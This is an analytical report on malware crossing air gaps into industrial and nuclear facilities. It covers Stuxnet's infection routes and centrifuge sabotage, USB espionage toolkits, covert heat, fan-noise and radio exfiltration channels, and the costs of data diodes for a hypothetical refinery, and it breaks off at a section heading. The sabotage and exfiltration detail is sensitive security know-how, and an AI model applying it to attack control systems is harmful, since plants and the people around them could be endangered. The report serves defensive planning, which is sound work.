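No network connection crosses an air gap, but people still carry files, drives and laptops across it. Attackers have used those people to deliver malware, mostly without their knowledge. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, at least two and a half years after its first release. David Sanger of the New York Times later attributed it to the United States and Israel, citing officials who knew about the operation.

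A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The rotor is the weak part. Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the pressure on the rotor's wall rises with the rotor's speed and with the gas pressure, so an attacker can break the rotor by raising either. Stuxnet contained one attack on rotor speed and another on gas pressure.

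### How Stuxnet got in

The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files, which hold the programs that engineers write for Siemens controllers. It infected a computer when someone opened an infected project in Siemens' programming software, so it could spread only between computers used to program controllers. Langner concludes that someone either installed it directly on a victim's machine, probably an engineer's laptop, or passed on a USB drive containing an infected project.

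Journalists have since given two accounts of who that person was. In 2019, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk wrote for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who got into Natanz in 2007 and either installed the malware or infected a colleague's system. In 2024, Modderkolk's own newspaper, de Volkskrant, identified the recruit as a Dutch engineer. Both accounts depend heavily on anonymous intelligence sources. They agree that someone authorized to be on the site brought the malware in, which fits the way the 2007 version spread.

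The versions released from June 2009 could copy themselves to other computers on the same local network and to any USB drive plugged in. From March 2010, viewing an infected drive's contents was enough to infect a computer. Langner takes this change as a sign that the attackers could no longer infect the right people's computers directly, or that contractors they could not reach had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack.

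Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the antivirus company Symantec in 2011, used the records in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one organisation, somebody had put the same infected USB drive into three computers. The shortest time between the attackers finishing a version and its first infection was 12 hours, and the median was 26 days. The 12-hour case suggests that the attackers had a quick way into at least one of the five organisations, unless a computer's clock was wrong.

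The evidence is weaker for the last step, from these organisations into the plant. Symantec suggests, in what it calls speculation, that a contractor or an insider introduced the malware and that a USB drive carried it across the final gap to a programming computer that was never connected to an untrusted network. Langner is more confident that contractors brought it in. They worked at Natanz and for other clients, their security was weaker than the plant's, and they connected their laptops and drives to its most critical systems. Langner contrasts this route with "crawling through fifteen firewalls, three data diodes, and an intrusion detection system".

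Stuxnet probably left Natanz by the same route, with contractors who carried it to their other clients, whose own contractors took it further. Some of those companies had remote connections to distant offices, which let it cross continents. By the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner shows that, contrary to a popular story, an engineer's laptop could not have caught it from an infected controller at Natanz and released it onto the internet, because the controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that infects computers.

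### Sabotage without live commands

Stuxnet's makers could not count on a live connection to the target network, which would have let them look around and try again after a mistake. They therefore built everything needed for the sabotage into the malware beforehand.

A computer infected with Stuxnet that had internet access sent information to the attackers' servers, including whether it had Siemens' programming software, and could download new code. Infected computers on the same local network compared versions of Stuxnet, and the older copy replaced itself with the newer one. A single USB drive could therefore update every infected machine on an isolated network. Iran blocked the connections to the attackers' servers in August 2010. According to Langner, Stuxnet kept running and its makers could not stop it, because it contained no instruction for removing its code from a controller.

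The attackers worked without feedback, so they had to know the plant in detail. Symantec thinks they needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control equipment for testing, and estimates that five to ten core developers might have spent six months on the work. Langner argues they also needed to test on a working cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in speed and pressure.

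The malware also had to recognise its target without help. It could infect almost any Windows computer, but the 2009 and 2010 versions altered a controller only if it was a Siemens S7-315-2 connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. A frequency converter sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Stuxnet had a version of its attack for each make and used the one that matched the more common make at the site. Some converters report their frequency in hertz and some in tenths of a hertz, so the code worked out the unit from the size of the numbers.

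After infecting a controller, the malware monitored the converters' reports, expecting frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz. A counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104 before the attack could proceed. It could rise by at most 60 a minute, so the wait was at least

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes ≈ 12.9 days

The attack did not begin immediately after the infection, so an engineer who tested the equipment just then would have found nothing wrong. The delay also made the attack less likely to start in a cascade that was not in normal operation.

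### What it did to the centrifuges

The 2007 version attacked Iran's centrifuges through gas pressure. The centrifuges broke so often that engineers had built a protection system to keep a cascade running without the broken ones. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest. If losing several machines raised the pressure in a stage, an exhaust valve opened to release gas.

Stuxnet took control of this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and to the controller's legitimate program. Meanwhile, it closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas flowed in but could not get out. The exhaust valves should have opened, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware had changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal.

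The attack on the protection system also caused the dangerous condition. An attacker at Marsh End would need two steps to do this, because the safety controller is separate from the ordinary controller. If the attackers had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have turned solid and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. The code monitored the centrifuges closely, and Langner concludes that it stopped before that point. In his reading, the aim was to wear out the rotors so that they broke later, apparently by themselves. McDonald and colleagues put more weight on the danger, writing that closing the valves would have seriously damaged the centrifuges and the whole enrichment system.

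The later versions changed the rotors' speed instead. Symantec gives the commands in hertz and Langner gives the speeds in revolutions per minute (rpm), but the figures match when the hertz values are multiplied by 60.

| Stage of the attack | Frequency | Rotor speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 1,050 Hz | 63,000 rpm | About 13 days before the first attack |
| First attack | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 rpm | 15 minutes |
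| Normal operation | About 1,050 Hz | 63,000 rpm | About 27 days |
| Second attack | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz | 120 rpm, then 63,840 rpm | 50 minutes |

The cycle then repeated. The stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so the first attack increased the stress by a factor of (84,600 / 63,000)² ≈ 1.8. The second attack relied on resonance, which makes the rotor vibrate strongly at certain speeds below its normal one and may break it. Slowing the rotor almost to a stop and speeding it up again took it through each of these speeds twice.

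According to Langner, Stuxnet did not replay false readings during the speed attack, although many accounts say it did so there too. It had no need to, because it suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speeds stored in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those speeds would have kept showing the last normal values. The sound was harder to hide, and Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

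The speed attack also left the protection system working, so it could still cut off any centrifuge that failed. Disabling it would have taken little extra code. Langner treats this as further evidence that the attackers did not want mass destruction.

### What remains uncertain about Stuxnet

The code shows what Stuxnet was built to do much more clearly than what it achieved. Nobody outside Iran has published the number of controllers it infected. International inspectors' reports show problems at Natanz in 2009, but Langner notes that these could have had a different cause, and the centrifuges were an old design that Iran had never managed to run reliably. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, inferred the often-quoted figure of about 1,000 damaged centrifuges from the number of machines Iran had taken out of service.

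Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme by two years. The estimate is uncertain, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage. A plant with that many spares can replace broken machines quickly, though its engineers may lose much more time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Seventeen toolkits that used USB drives

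Stuxnet is unusual because its purpose was sabotage. Most malware known to have crossed an air gap was built to steal documents, so it also had to get them out of the isolated network.

The antivirus company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built for isolated networks, some made 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, ran on Windows, and did some kind of spying. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' feature for starting programs automatically from a drive.

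ESET divides malware attacks on isolated networks into two groups. In the larger group, the attackers first infect an ordinary computer with internet access, often by e-mail. The malware waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive and copies itself onto it. When the same person later uses that drive on the isolated network, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. The drive eventually returns to the first computer, which sends the files to the attackers over the internet. Attacks in the smaller group involve no online computer, and somebody on the site appears to have prepared the drive and collected the files by hand.

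About half the toolkits could only move data out, so their makers had to decide beforehand which files to steal. The others could also carry commands in, but most of these supported only a few, such as copying files whose names matched a pattern or running a program stored on the drive.

Agent.BTZ, an early example, got into classified American military networks in 2008. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the infection began when somebody put a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Some experts attribute it to Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, but ESET notes that others are not convinced.

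American intelligence built similar tools, including Brutal Kangaroo, a Central Intelligence Agency toolkit whose manuals WikiLeaks published in 2017. Korn, Quester and colleagues (2021) describe it in *IT-Bedrohungslage in Bezug auf industrielle Steuerungssysteme und kritische Infrastrukturen*, a threat survey for Germany's nuclear safety research body. As infected drives circulated through an organisation, the toolkit could link several isolated networks to one another and to the attackers. The resulting network was slow and did not appear on any of the organisation's diagrams. ESET counts Brutal Kangaroo among three toolkits known only from the leaked documents, because its researchers had found no samples in use.

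The finding about USB drives is strong, but it partly follows from the way ESET chose its cases. ESET included only malware that could send data out of an isolated system by a hidden offline channel, so the sample would exclude malware that arrived inside a new controller and sent no data out. ESET also points out that isolated computers don't send reports to antivirus companies. Cases therefore take longer to come to light, and some probably never do. In Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*, Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the study, calls USB drives "the one and only point of entry ever observed", which leaves open the possibility that undetected attacks used other routes.

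Dorais-Joncas also says that many of the toolkits relied on flaws that already had patches. An isolated computer gets its patches late because somebody has to bring them in, often on a USB drive. Each time, Marsh End's engineers would have to weigh the risk of leaving a flaw unpatched against the risk of bringing in malware with the patch. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever staff can manage without them, preventing programs from running directly from a drive, and cleaning every drive before it enters. Cleaning usually requires a separate scanning station, which costs money and takes staff time.

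### GoldenJackal and the travelling drive

This kind of spying works slowly. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and on a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET calls the attackers GoldenJackal and does not link them to any particular government.

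In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, malware on an internet-connected computer copied itself to any USB drive inserted there. On the isolated computer, it probably appeared as a folder with a name the user knew, so that the user would open it. Opening it installed the malware, which wrote a description of the isolated computer to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, the attackers received the description and sent programs chosen for the isolated computer. The next time the drive was inserted there, these programs ran without anyone opening a file.

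The drive had to make a second trip into the network and back before the attackers received any stolen files. If an embassy employee took it in every Monday and brought it out every Friday, the attackers would learn what they had infected at the end of the first week and get their first documents at the end of the second. A spy can tolerate that delay, but it is much less practical for someone trying to control a chemical process, which can change in seconds. This helps to explain why Stuxnet's makers put every decision into the code.

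ESET inferred parts of the reconstruction. It did not find the component that copied itself to the drives, or the one that put stolen documents on them, and based its description partly on tools the group used elsewhere. It also does not know how the attackers infected the first computer. GoldenJackal built two different toolkits for isolated networks within five years, which ESET considers quite unusual because such attacks take far more resources than attacks on connected systems.

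### Davis-Besse and Gundremmingen

Malware has also got into nuclear plants that nobody was targeting. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was never air-gapped. Its network was connected to its owner's corporate network, which a firewall protected from the internet. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm spread across the internet by sending itself to random addresses. The firewall blocked the type of message Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased line into the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server and reached the plant through that line.

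NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) reports that the worm's copies then flooded the network until the plant's computers could no longer communicate. By 4:50 p.m. the safety parameter display, which shows the reactor's most important readings on one screen, had failed. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer had failed by 5:13 p.m. and was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection systems kept working. The worm existed only in the server's working memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down.

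The worm had no physical effect, partly because the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, after workers found a hole in its lid. According to OODA Loop (2003), the display also had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect. The NRC (2003) said that neither of the lost systems affects the safe operation of a plant, and that its rules already required safety systems to be isolated or to send data without receiving any.

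Edward Markey, a member of Congress, was not satisfied and wrote to the NRC that October to ask what would have happened at a working reactor. He remarked that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The display was a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misread the state of the reactor. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. So the worm could not have stopped a working reactor from shutting down, but it would have made the operators' job harder in an emergency.

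The company had two chances to prevent the infection. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned plants in February 2002 about outside connections that bypass their defences, but the company's information technology staff dealt with the warning without telling the plant's engineers. Afterwards, the company began recording every external connection and put a second firewall between the corporate network and the plant.

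In April 2016, RWE, the operator of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant northwest of Munich, Germany, said it had found malware on a computer in the plant's B unit. Steitz and Auchard reported for Reuters that workers had fitted the system in 2008 with software for displaying data from the equipment that moves fuel rods. Malware was also on 18 removable drives, most of them USB sticks, used with office computers that were separate from the plant's operating systems. ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems* says that the route was unknown. The drives are an obvious possible source, but they could also have picked up the malware from a computer that was already infected.

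Two of the programs, Ramnit and Conficker, were common criminal malware for stealing data such as passwords. According to the BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses*, RWE said the malware could not activate, update itself or steal anything because the infected systems had no internet connection. RWE reported no effect on the plant. A spokesman quoted by Security Affairs said the systems controlling the nuclear process were analogue. These assurances all come from the operator, but they are plausible for malware designed to send data to criminals.

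Isolation protected Gundremmingen because Ramnit and Conficker depended on their makers' servers. It would not have protected the plant in the same way against Stuxnet, which carried its instructions with it. Among other Windows flaws, Stuxnet used the one that had made Conficker famous, which Microsoft had patched in October 2008. An attacker with Stuxnet's aims could have reached the same computer at Gundremmingen by whatever route the criminals' malware took by accident.

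### Heat, sound, light and radio

Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed many of the known ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a removable drive. Schneier on Security's *Jumping Air Gaps* (2018) lists several, including changing the noise of a computer's fan, warming the air in a pattern that a neighbouring computer can detect, and blinking a disk drive's light at a camera on a drone outside the window. The team also got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

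Each method needs malware on the isolated computer to produce the signal and a nearby device ready to receive it. To send data through heat, for instance, a program makes the processor work hard to represent a one and lets it cool to represent a zero. Because the malware must already be on the computer, these channels cannot cause the first infection and can only replace the drive as a way to carry data back out.

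The channels also vary greatly in speed. The table gives results that Guri's team published between 2014 and 2016 and shows how long each channel would take at top speed to send a 256-bit encryption key or a one-megabyte document.

| Channel | Distance | Speed | 256-bit key | One megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, between two computers (BitWhisper) | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
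| Fan noise, to a phone (Fansmitter) | Up to 8 m | Up to 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | About a year |
| Radio waves from a display cable, to a phone (AirHopper) | 1–7 m | 13–60 bytes a second | Half a second | 4.6 hours |

A spy could use any of the three channels to steal a password or a key. Only the radio channel would be practical for documents, and somebody would have to leave a phone within a few metres for hours. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a channel, although there have been alleged sightings, and its researchers advise defenders to deal with USB drives first. That is sensible for most organisations, though a hidden signal would be harder to notice than an infected drive.

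For Marsh End, the more serious possibility is a signal going inwards to malware already there. The heat channel works in both directions, and even at its slowest it could deliver a one-bit trigger in about an hour. Moving any internet-connected computer more than 40 centimetres from the isolated one would put it beyond the range the team measured.

### Which barrier failed?

The air gaps at Natanz and the embassy blocked all network traffic, but the controls on the computers and drives that people carried across them failed. Davis-Besse's firewall also enforced its rule correctly, but the worm bypassed it. At Gundremmingen, the controls on what could enter failed in some way that RWE did not explain, but the malware was useless to the people who wrote it because there was no internet connection.

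| Case | Barrier in place | What got past it | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, from 2007 | Air gap | Engineers' computers and USB drives | Designed to break rotors, number broken uncertain |
| Embassy in Belarus, from 2019 | Air gap | USB drives | None, since the aim was to steal files |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Firewall | A consultant's line behind the firewall | None, but two monitoring systems failed for hours |
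| Gundremmingen, found in 2016 | No internet connection | Unknown, possibly USB drives | None reported |

An outward-pointing data diode would have changed the result only at Davis-Besse. Between the corporate network and the plant, it would have stopped Slammer even with the consultant's line in use, because that line ended on the corporate side. A diode pointing inward would have let the worm through, because Slammer fitted into one 376-byte packet and needed no reply. Slammer is therefore an exception to the rule that network attacks depend on feedback.

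Hardware write protection might have stopped Stuxnet at the last step, because the malware used the controllers' ordinary program-loading functions rather than a secret flaw. Authorised updates are again the difficulty, because the protection must be off while they are loaded. Symantec found that the 2009 and 2010 versions tried to infect suitable controllers every 15 minutes. If Marsh End unlocked its switch for six hours to load a new program from an infected workstation, malware with that timing would get 24 attempts.

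Stuxnet also shows why engineers should check the controller's program from a separate computer afterwards. It altered Siemens' programming software to hide its own code from engineers. According to Symantec, an engineer using an uninfected computer could recognise the infection from the first instructions of the controller's main program.

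## What does isolation cost to buy and to run?

A data diode can cost from about $70 to more than $100,000. After buying one, Marsh End would have to run a network that nobody could log in to, update or repair from outside. Over ten years, that work could cost more than the diode. Electricity companies may recover some of the money, because the rules for the North American grid impose fewer requirements on some systems that have no two-way connection.

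### What the expensive products include

Story and den Besten report that some commercial diodes cost over $100,000. One of their sources is a 2012 magazine article, so the figure may be out of date. (CS)2AI and KPMG's *Control System Cybersecurity Annual Report 2024* (2024), a survey by an association of control-system security workers and an accounting firm, says diodes have recently become cheaper and simpler, but gives no prices. Manufacturers also sell smaller industrial models for less, but they usually quote prices only on request, so the prices of these models are hard to compare.

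The $70 for a home-built diode doesn't include the computer on each side or the engineer's time. At an assumed $80 an hour, four weeks of a Marsh End engineer's time to build and test the link would cost $12,800.

The extra money a commercial buyer spends goes mostly toward software. The plant in Owl Cyber Defense's *Nuclear Power Facility Meets US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cybersecurity Regulations* bought one connector for its PI historian and another for Modbus, a common industrial protocol. A plant with a home-built diode has to write its own connectors, which can be easy. Story and den Besten publish a program of about 40 lines that relays MQTT, a messaging protocol common among small networked devices. A connector for a commercial historian would be harder to write, and someone would have to retest it after every upgrade.

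Commercial software also ties the buyer to one vendor, because different vendors' products do not work together. Open-source programs run on converters from any maker, but they can carry legal costs. Story and den Besten warn that lidi's error correction may infringe Qualcomm patents, while pydiode and UDPcast use techniques in the public domain.

The higher price may also cover certification and 24-hour technical support. A nuclear plant may need the certificate to satisfy its regulator. Marsh End has no such regulator, so it could start with a $70 diode, find out which data its planners actually use, and only then ask vendors for quotes. Story and den Besten suggest such a trial.

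### Repairing the compressor without a remote login

With an outward diode, the firm that built Marsh End's compressor can no longer log in to adjust it. Ahmed (2023), in *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity*, considers this a minor problem for most critical operations because they need staff on site anyway. But those staff are mostly operators, few of whom can repair a compressor's control software. Keeping one specialist on site for all 168 hours of the week would take at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after holidays and illness. Marsh End would more likely pay for visits and accept that the compressor might stand idle while a technician travels.

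Much remote access is for monitoring, which doesn't need an inward path. When the (CS)2AI and KPMG survey asked what vendors and integrators could do with the controllers they reached remotely, 59% of the answers were monitoring and 41% were control. A gateway could keep the monitoring going by sending the same measurements outwards.

Another option is to give the vendor its own sensors. *Cyber Security Isolation for Maintenance, Monitoring, and Diagnostic Applications* (2016), from the power industry research institute EPRI, calls this functional isolation. Marsh End could fix a second set of vibration sensors to the compressor and connect them to a separate network that the vendor reaches over the internet. The two networks would share no sensors, wiring or data. The equipment costs more, but the vendor gets live data and can change its sensors' settings. EPRI adds that staff must not use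 such data to run the plant unless somebody has evaluated it.

EPRI wrote the report because uncertainty about cyber security was slowing the adoption of monitoring technology that could reduce labour at power plants. Any labour savings lost to that delay are an indirect cost of isolation.

Remote maintenance also gives attackers a common way in. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an article on a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that half of the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through third-party maintenance links. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access. For plants that keep remote access, the SANS Institute recommends sending every connection through a controlled gateway, recording the sessions and requiring explicit approval for privileged actions. These controls also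 cost money and take staff time, so it would be fairer to compare the diode with a well-run remote-access system than with an open modem line.

### Carrying patches and virus signatures by hand

Antivirus programs recognise known malware by its signatures, which their makers update constantly. A connected computer downloads the updates itself. If Marsh End were isolated, someone would have to download each update outside, scan it, carry it in, install it and record the installation.

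Suppose Marsh End brought in signatures every week and patches every month, and each trip took three hours. That makes 64 trips and 192 hours a year, which would cost $15,360 at $80 an hour. A $100,000 gateway spread over ten years would cost $10,000 a year. The example shows how the labor for routine updates can cost more than a gateway, but all its figures except the gateway's price are invented, and published measurements from real plants are scarce.

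The calculation counts only the work that isolation adds. It leaves out testing patches and waiting for a suitable moment to restart machines, which every refinery has to do whether or not it is connected. In the (CS)2AI and KPMG report, Brian Brammeier, who runs the security company Opscura, says that downtime for security work often costs more than the whole security project. That is a vendor's opinion, and it mostly concerns rebuilding networks, but it suggests that Marsh End should install its diode during a shutdown it has already planned.

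With weekly trips, the signatures are also on average three days older than with daily updates. This makes common malware a little more likely to get through, but makes no difference for malware written for one target, since no signature exists for it.

Ahmed suggests delivering patches under strict controls through a second, inward diode that the plant could leave disabled most of the time. That would save trips, but it would let data flow inward again whenever somebody enabled the diode.

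### Scanning stations

A scanning station is a computer outside the protected network that checks each drive before it goes in. Connected plants need scanning too, because their engineers also carry laptops and USB drives. *2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024), a SANS survey of more than 530 people, found that 69% had a formal programme for removable media. Isolation therefore mainly increases how much a plant uses the stations, rather than creating the need for them.

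Older plants may need unusual scanning equipment. *PMMD (Portable Media and Mobile Device) Protection in the Nuclear Industry*, from OPSWAT, which sells scanning products, mentions floppy disks among the media that nuclear sites carry into isolated areas. The scanning station also needs its own updates. Every drive passes through it, so an infected station could contaminate all of them.

Marsh End can reduce the number of trips. Waterfall Security describes a nuclear plant that added file copying to its outward gateway so that staff would need removable media less often. For files going in, Marsh End could use write-once discs and destroy them after use. A disc can still bring malware in, but it could not carry stolen files or a description of the network back out the way the drives at the embassy in Belarus did.

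### Clocks, local servers and monitoring

Computers on an office network usually set their clocks by requesting the time from a server and waiting for its reply. No reply can reach a computer behind an outward diode. A clock that gains 20 parts per million would be 1.7 seconds fast after a day and 52 seconds fast after a month. It would then differ by more than a minute and a half from a clock with the opposite error, and engineers investigating a shutdown could not tell from the records whether the valve closed before or after the temperature rose.

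The usual solution is a clock inside the plant that receives satellite time signals. Marsh End could also send the time outwards through the gateway, so that the business copy of the historian matches the original. But a satellite receiver is a radio on the protected side, so somebody nearby could transmit a false time to it. Its output should carry only the time, and operators should have another clock to compare it with.

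Other services need local copies for the same reason, possibly including the servers that check passwords, issue software licences and distribute patches. Each is another machine for Marsh End to buy, back up and maintain, and the company's central computer department cannot do the work from its own offices.

A gateway limits outside monitoring but can still send out logs and alerts, as OPSWAT's *Data Diodes and NERC CIP* points out. An analyst at headquarters could see that an unfamiliar program had started on the engineers' workstation, but could not query or disconnect the workstation remotely and would have to telephone somebody at the refinery to do it. With an air gap, the alert would stay inside the isolated network until somebody carried it out by hand.

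So the burden falls mainly on staff, who are already scarce. Of the plant owners and operators surveyed by (CS)2AI and KPMG, 37% named insufficient personnel as one of the greatest obstacles to reducing their exposure to attack, yet none of the executives or managers chose extra security staff as a top return on investment. In Christopher's survey, two-thirds of respondents called people the greatest risk, but 52% spent much of their security budget on technology and only 25% spent a comparable share on the workforce. A company that budgets this way might buy a diode but not pay for the staff needed to carry patches into the isolated network.

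### What the grid's rules give back

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid, known as CIP (critical infrastructure protection). The standards class computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. Many duties also depend on whether a system has external routable connectivity, meaning that someone outside its electronic boundary can reach it over a two-way network connection. A system whose only link is an outward diode does not have this connectivity.

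The owner of a medium-impact substation with a two-way link through a firewall must route remote users through an intermediate computer, encrypt their sessions, require a second proof of identity and be able to cut off a vendor. According to Trout, a security vendor that has tabulated the duties, these rules in CIP-005-7 apply to medium-impact systems only if they have external routable connectivity. More recently, the US energy regulator ordered monitoring of traffic inside the network for all high-impact systems, but only for medium-impact ones with external routable connectivity (Federal Register, 2025).

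| Duty | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on remote users (CIP-005-7) | Applies | Only with a two-way routable link | Separate rules |
| Monitoring inside the network (CIP-015-1) | Applies | Only with a two-way routable link | Does not apply |
| Detecting malicious traffic (CIP-003-11) | Separate rules | Separate rules | Only with a two-way routable link |
| Assessing and applying patches (CIP-007) | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
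| Controls on removable media (CIP-010, or CIP-003 for low impact) | Applies | Applies | Applies |

OPSWAT goes much further and says that a diode can exempt a utility from "21 out of 26 rules in some NRC contexts". It does not identify the 21 rules or give a source, and the numbers do not match the NRC's own guidance, which lists 147 controls. The NRC regulates nuclear safety and does not write the grid standards, and the two systems are largely separate. For example, NERC's *CIP-005-7* (2022) exempts equipment at sites that the Canadian nuclear regulator oversees.

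Another vendor, Waterfall Security, counted just over 100 requirements in version 5 of the CIP standards and said that its gateways removed nearly 40% of them, whereas OPSWAT's figure works out at 81%. The two companies may have counted different things, but both sell diodes, so neither has a reason to choose a low number.

Under the CIP standards, a diode can remove whole groups of duties for medium-impact systems, including some of the most laborious. High-impact systems keep most of their duties, though a rule about remote users is easy to follow when nobody can connect remotely. Both kinds of system still have to manage patching and removable media, which isolation makes harder. A diode would also shorten the record-keeping in CIP-010, because it has no firewall rules to change. OPSWAT argues that a diode avoids this record-keeping, but CIP-010 also requires records of changes to the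 software on the protected systems.

Any fixed count also goes out of date. CIP-003 alone had three approved versions in March 2026, according to *The Lighthouse*, a column from a regional grid reliability body (Folkerth, 2026). The newest version adds controls for low-impact systems, including detecting malicious communications. NERC aimed these controls at a coordinated attack on many small sites (Federal Register, 2026). A diode may save more as more duties depend on whether a site has two-way links.

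The savings disappear if someone adds a two-way routable connection beside the diode. Marsh End would not get them anyway, because a refinery is not part of the grid.

### How many plants use diodes

Story and den Besten cite a survey by (CS)2AI and KPMG with more than 630 respondents. Among plant owners and operators, 29% said their organisation used unidirectional gateways or diodes to protect control systems, compared with 65% for firewalls. The 29% is surprisingly high for a technology found mostly in nuclear plants and government, but respondents chose to take part, and Waterfall was one of the sponsors. The survey also measured whether an organisation used each technology, not how many devices it had, so a company with one diode and fifty firewalls would appear in both figures.

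Organisations with mature security programmes used most technologies far more often than those with basic programmes. Firewalls were used by 81% of the mature group and 59% of the basic group, but diode use was nearly the same, at 28% and 26%. Perhaps the decision to use diodes depends more on an industry's regulators and habits than on how good its security staff are.

*ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (Parsons, 2023), a SANS survey with over 700 responses, found less enthusiasm for unidirectional gateways. Respondents ranked them among the three least important items for a security programme, and ranked detecting threats on portable devices among the top three. They may have been thinking of what they still lacked, but their ranking offers little support for the growth that (CS)2AI and KPMG expect.

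In the later SANS survey, Christopher found that 22% of respondents had control equipment on the office network or connected to both networks. Of these, 34% had safety systems on the same office network, or about 7% of all respondents. For them, an ordinary firewall and some rewiring would be a large improvement and would cost much less than a gateway.

### Does isolation lead to neglect?

Some security specialists worry that staff will stop patching and monitoring the systems behind a strong barrier. Christopher compares industrial networks to a sweet with a "hard shell, gooey center" and urges defenders to secure the centre too. The usual reply is that a network with fewer ways in needs less patching and monitoring.

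Both can be right, depending on whether isolation cuts the chance of infection by a larger factor than carelessness raises the chance of harm. The yearly risk is p × q, where p is the chance that malware enters the network in a given year and q is the chance that it then does serious harm before anyone stops it. Suppose that a connected Marsh End has p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, for a risk of 6%. If isolation cuts p to 0.02 but the staff grow careless and q triples to 0.9, the risk falls to 1.8%, so Marsh End is still safer.

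Suppose that isolation makes staff carry so many drives that p falls only to 0.1. With the same carelessness, the risk is 9%, and Marsh End would have been safer connected. Isolation helps if it reduces p by a larger factor than neglect increases q. An outward diode does better on this measure than an air gap, because data can leave without a drive and analysts outside can still read the logs.

The reply is also stronger for some flaws than for others. If a flaw can be exploited only by a message from outside, a diode blocks that message, and the patch can reasonably wait for the next shutdown. A flaw triggered by opening a file or plugging in a drive is as dangerous as before, and perhaps more so if staff use more drives, so Marsh End should patch those flaws first. Once malware is inside, though, it can spread between computers through the flaws whose patches were postponed.

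There is little direct evidence of neglect. Christopher offers a comparison as a warning, not a measurement, and a fair test would have to compare patching and monitoring at similar plants with and without isolation. But the grid's rules create an incentive for neglect. A utility that replaces a two-way link to a medium-impact substation with a diode no longer has to monitor the network inside, although the diode could carry the monitoring data out. For high-impact systems, the regulator requires monitoring whether or not there is a two-way link.

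## Can a plant stay connected and disconnect only in a crisis?

Marsh End could avoid many of these drawbacks by keeping its ordinary connections and cutting them only when an attack seemed likely. American and Australian cyber agencies now ask operators of essential services to prepare for this under an initiative called CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure). Australia published its first guidance in October 2025, and CISA announced an American version on 5 May 2026. According to CISA (2026), the two countries' agencies released joint guidance with the FBI and international partners on 28 July.

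CISA wants plans that "allow for safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", according to its website, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months. Under the joint guidance, operators should plan for "an extended period", with no figure given. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian agency said that a business might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the target makes companies plan for the loss.

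None of this is compulsory, but in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to matter in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack.

### Separate first, then isolate

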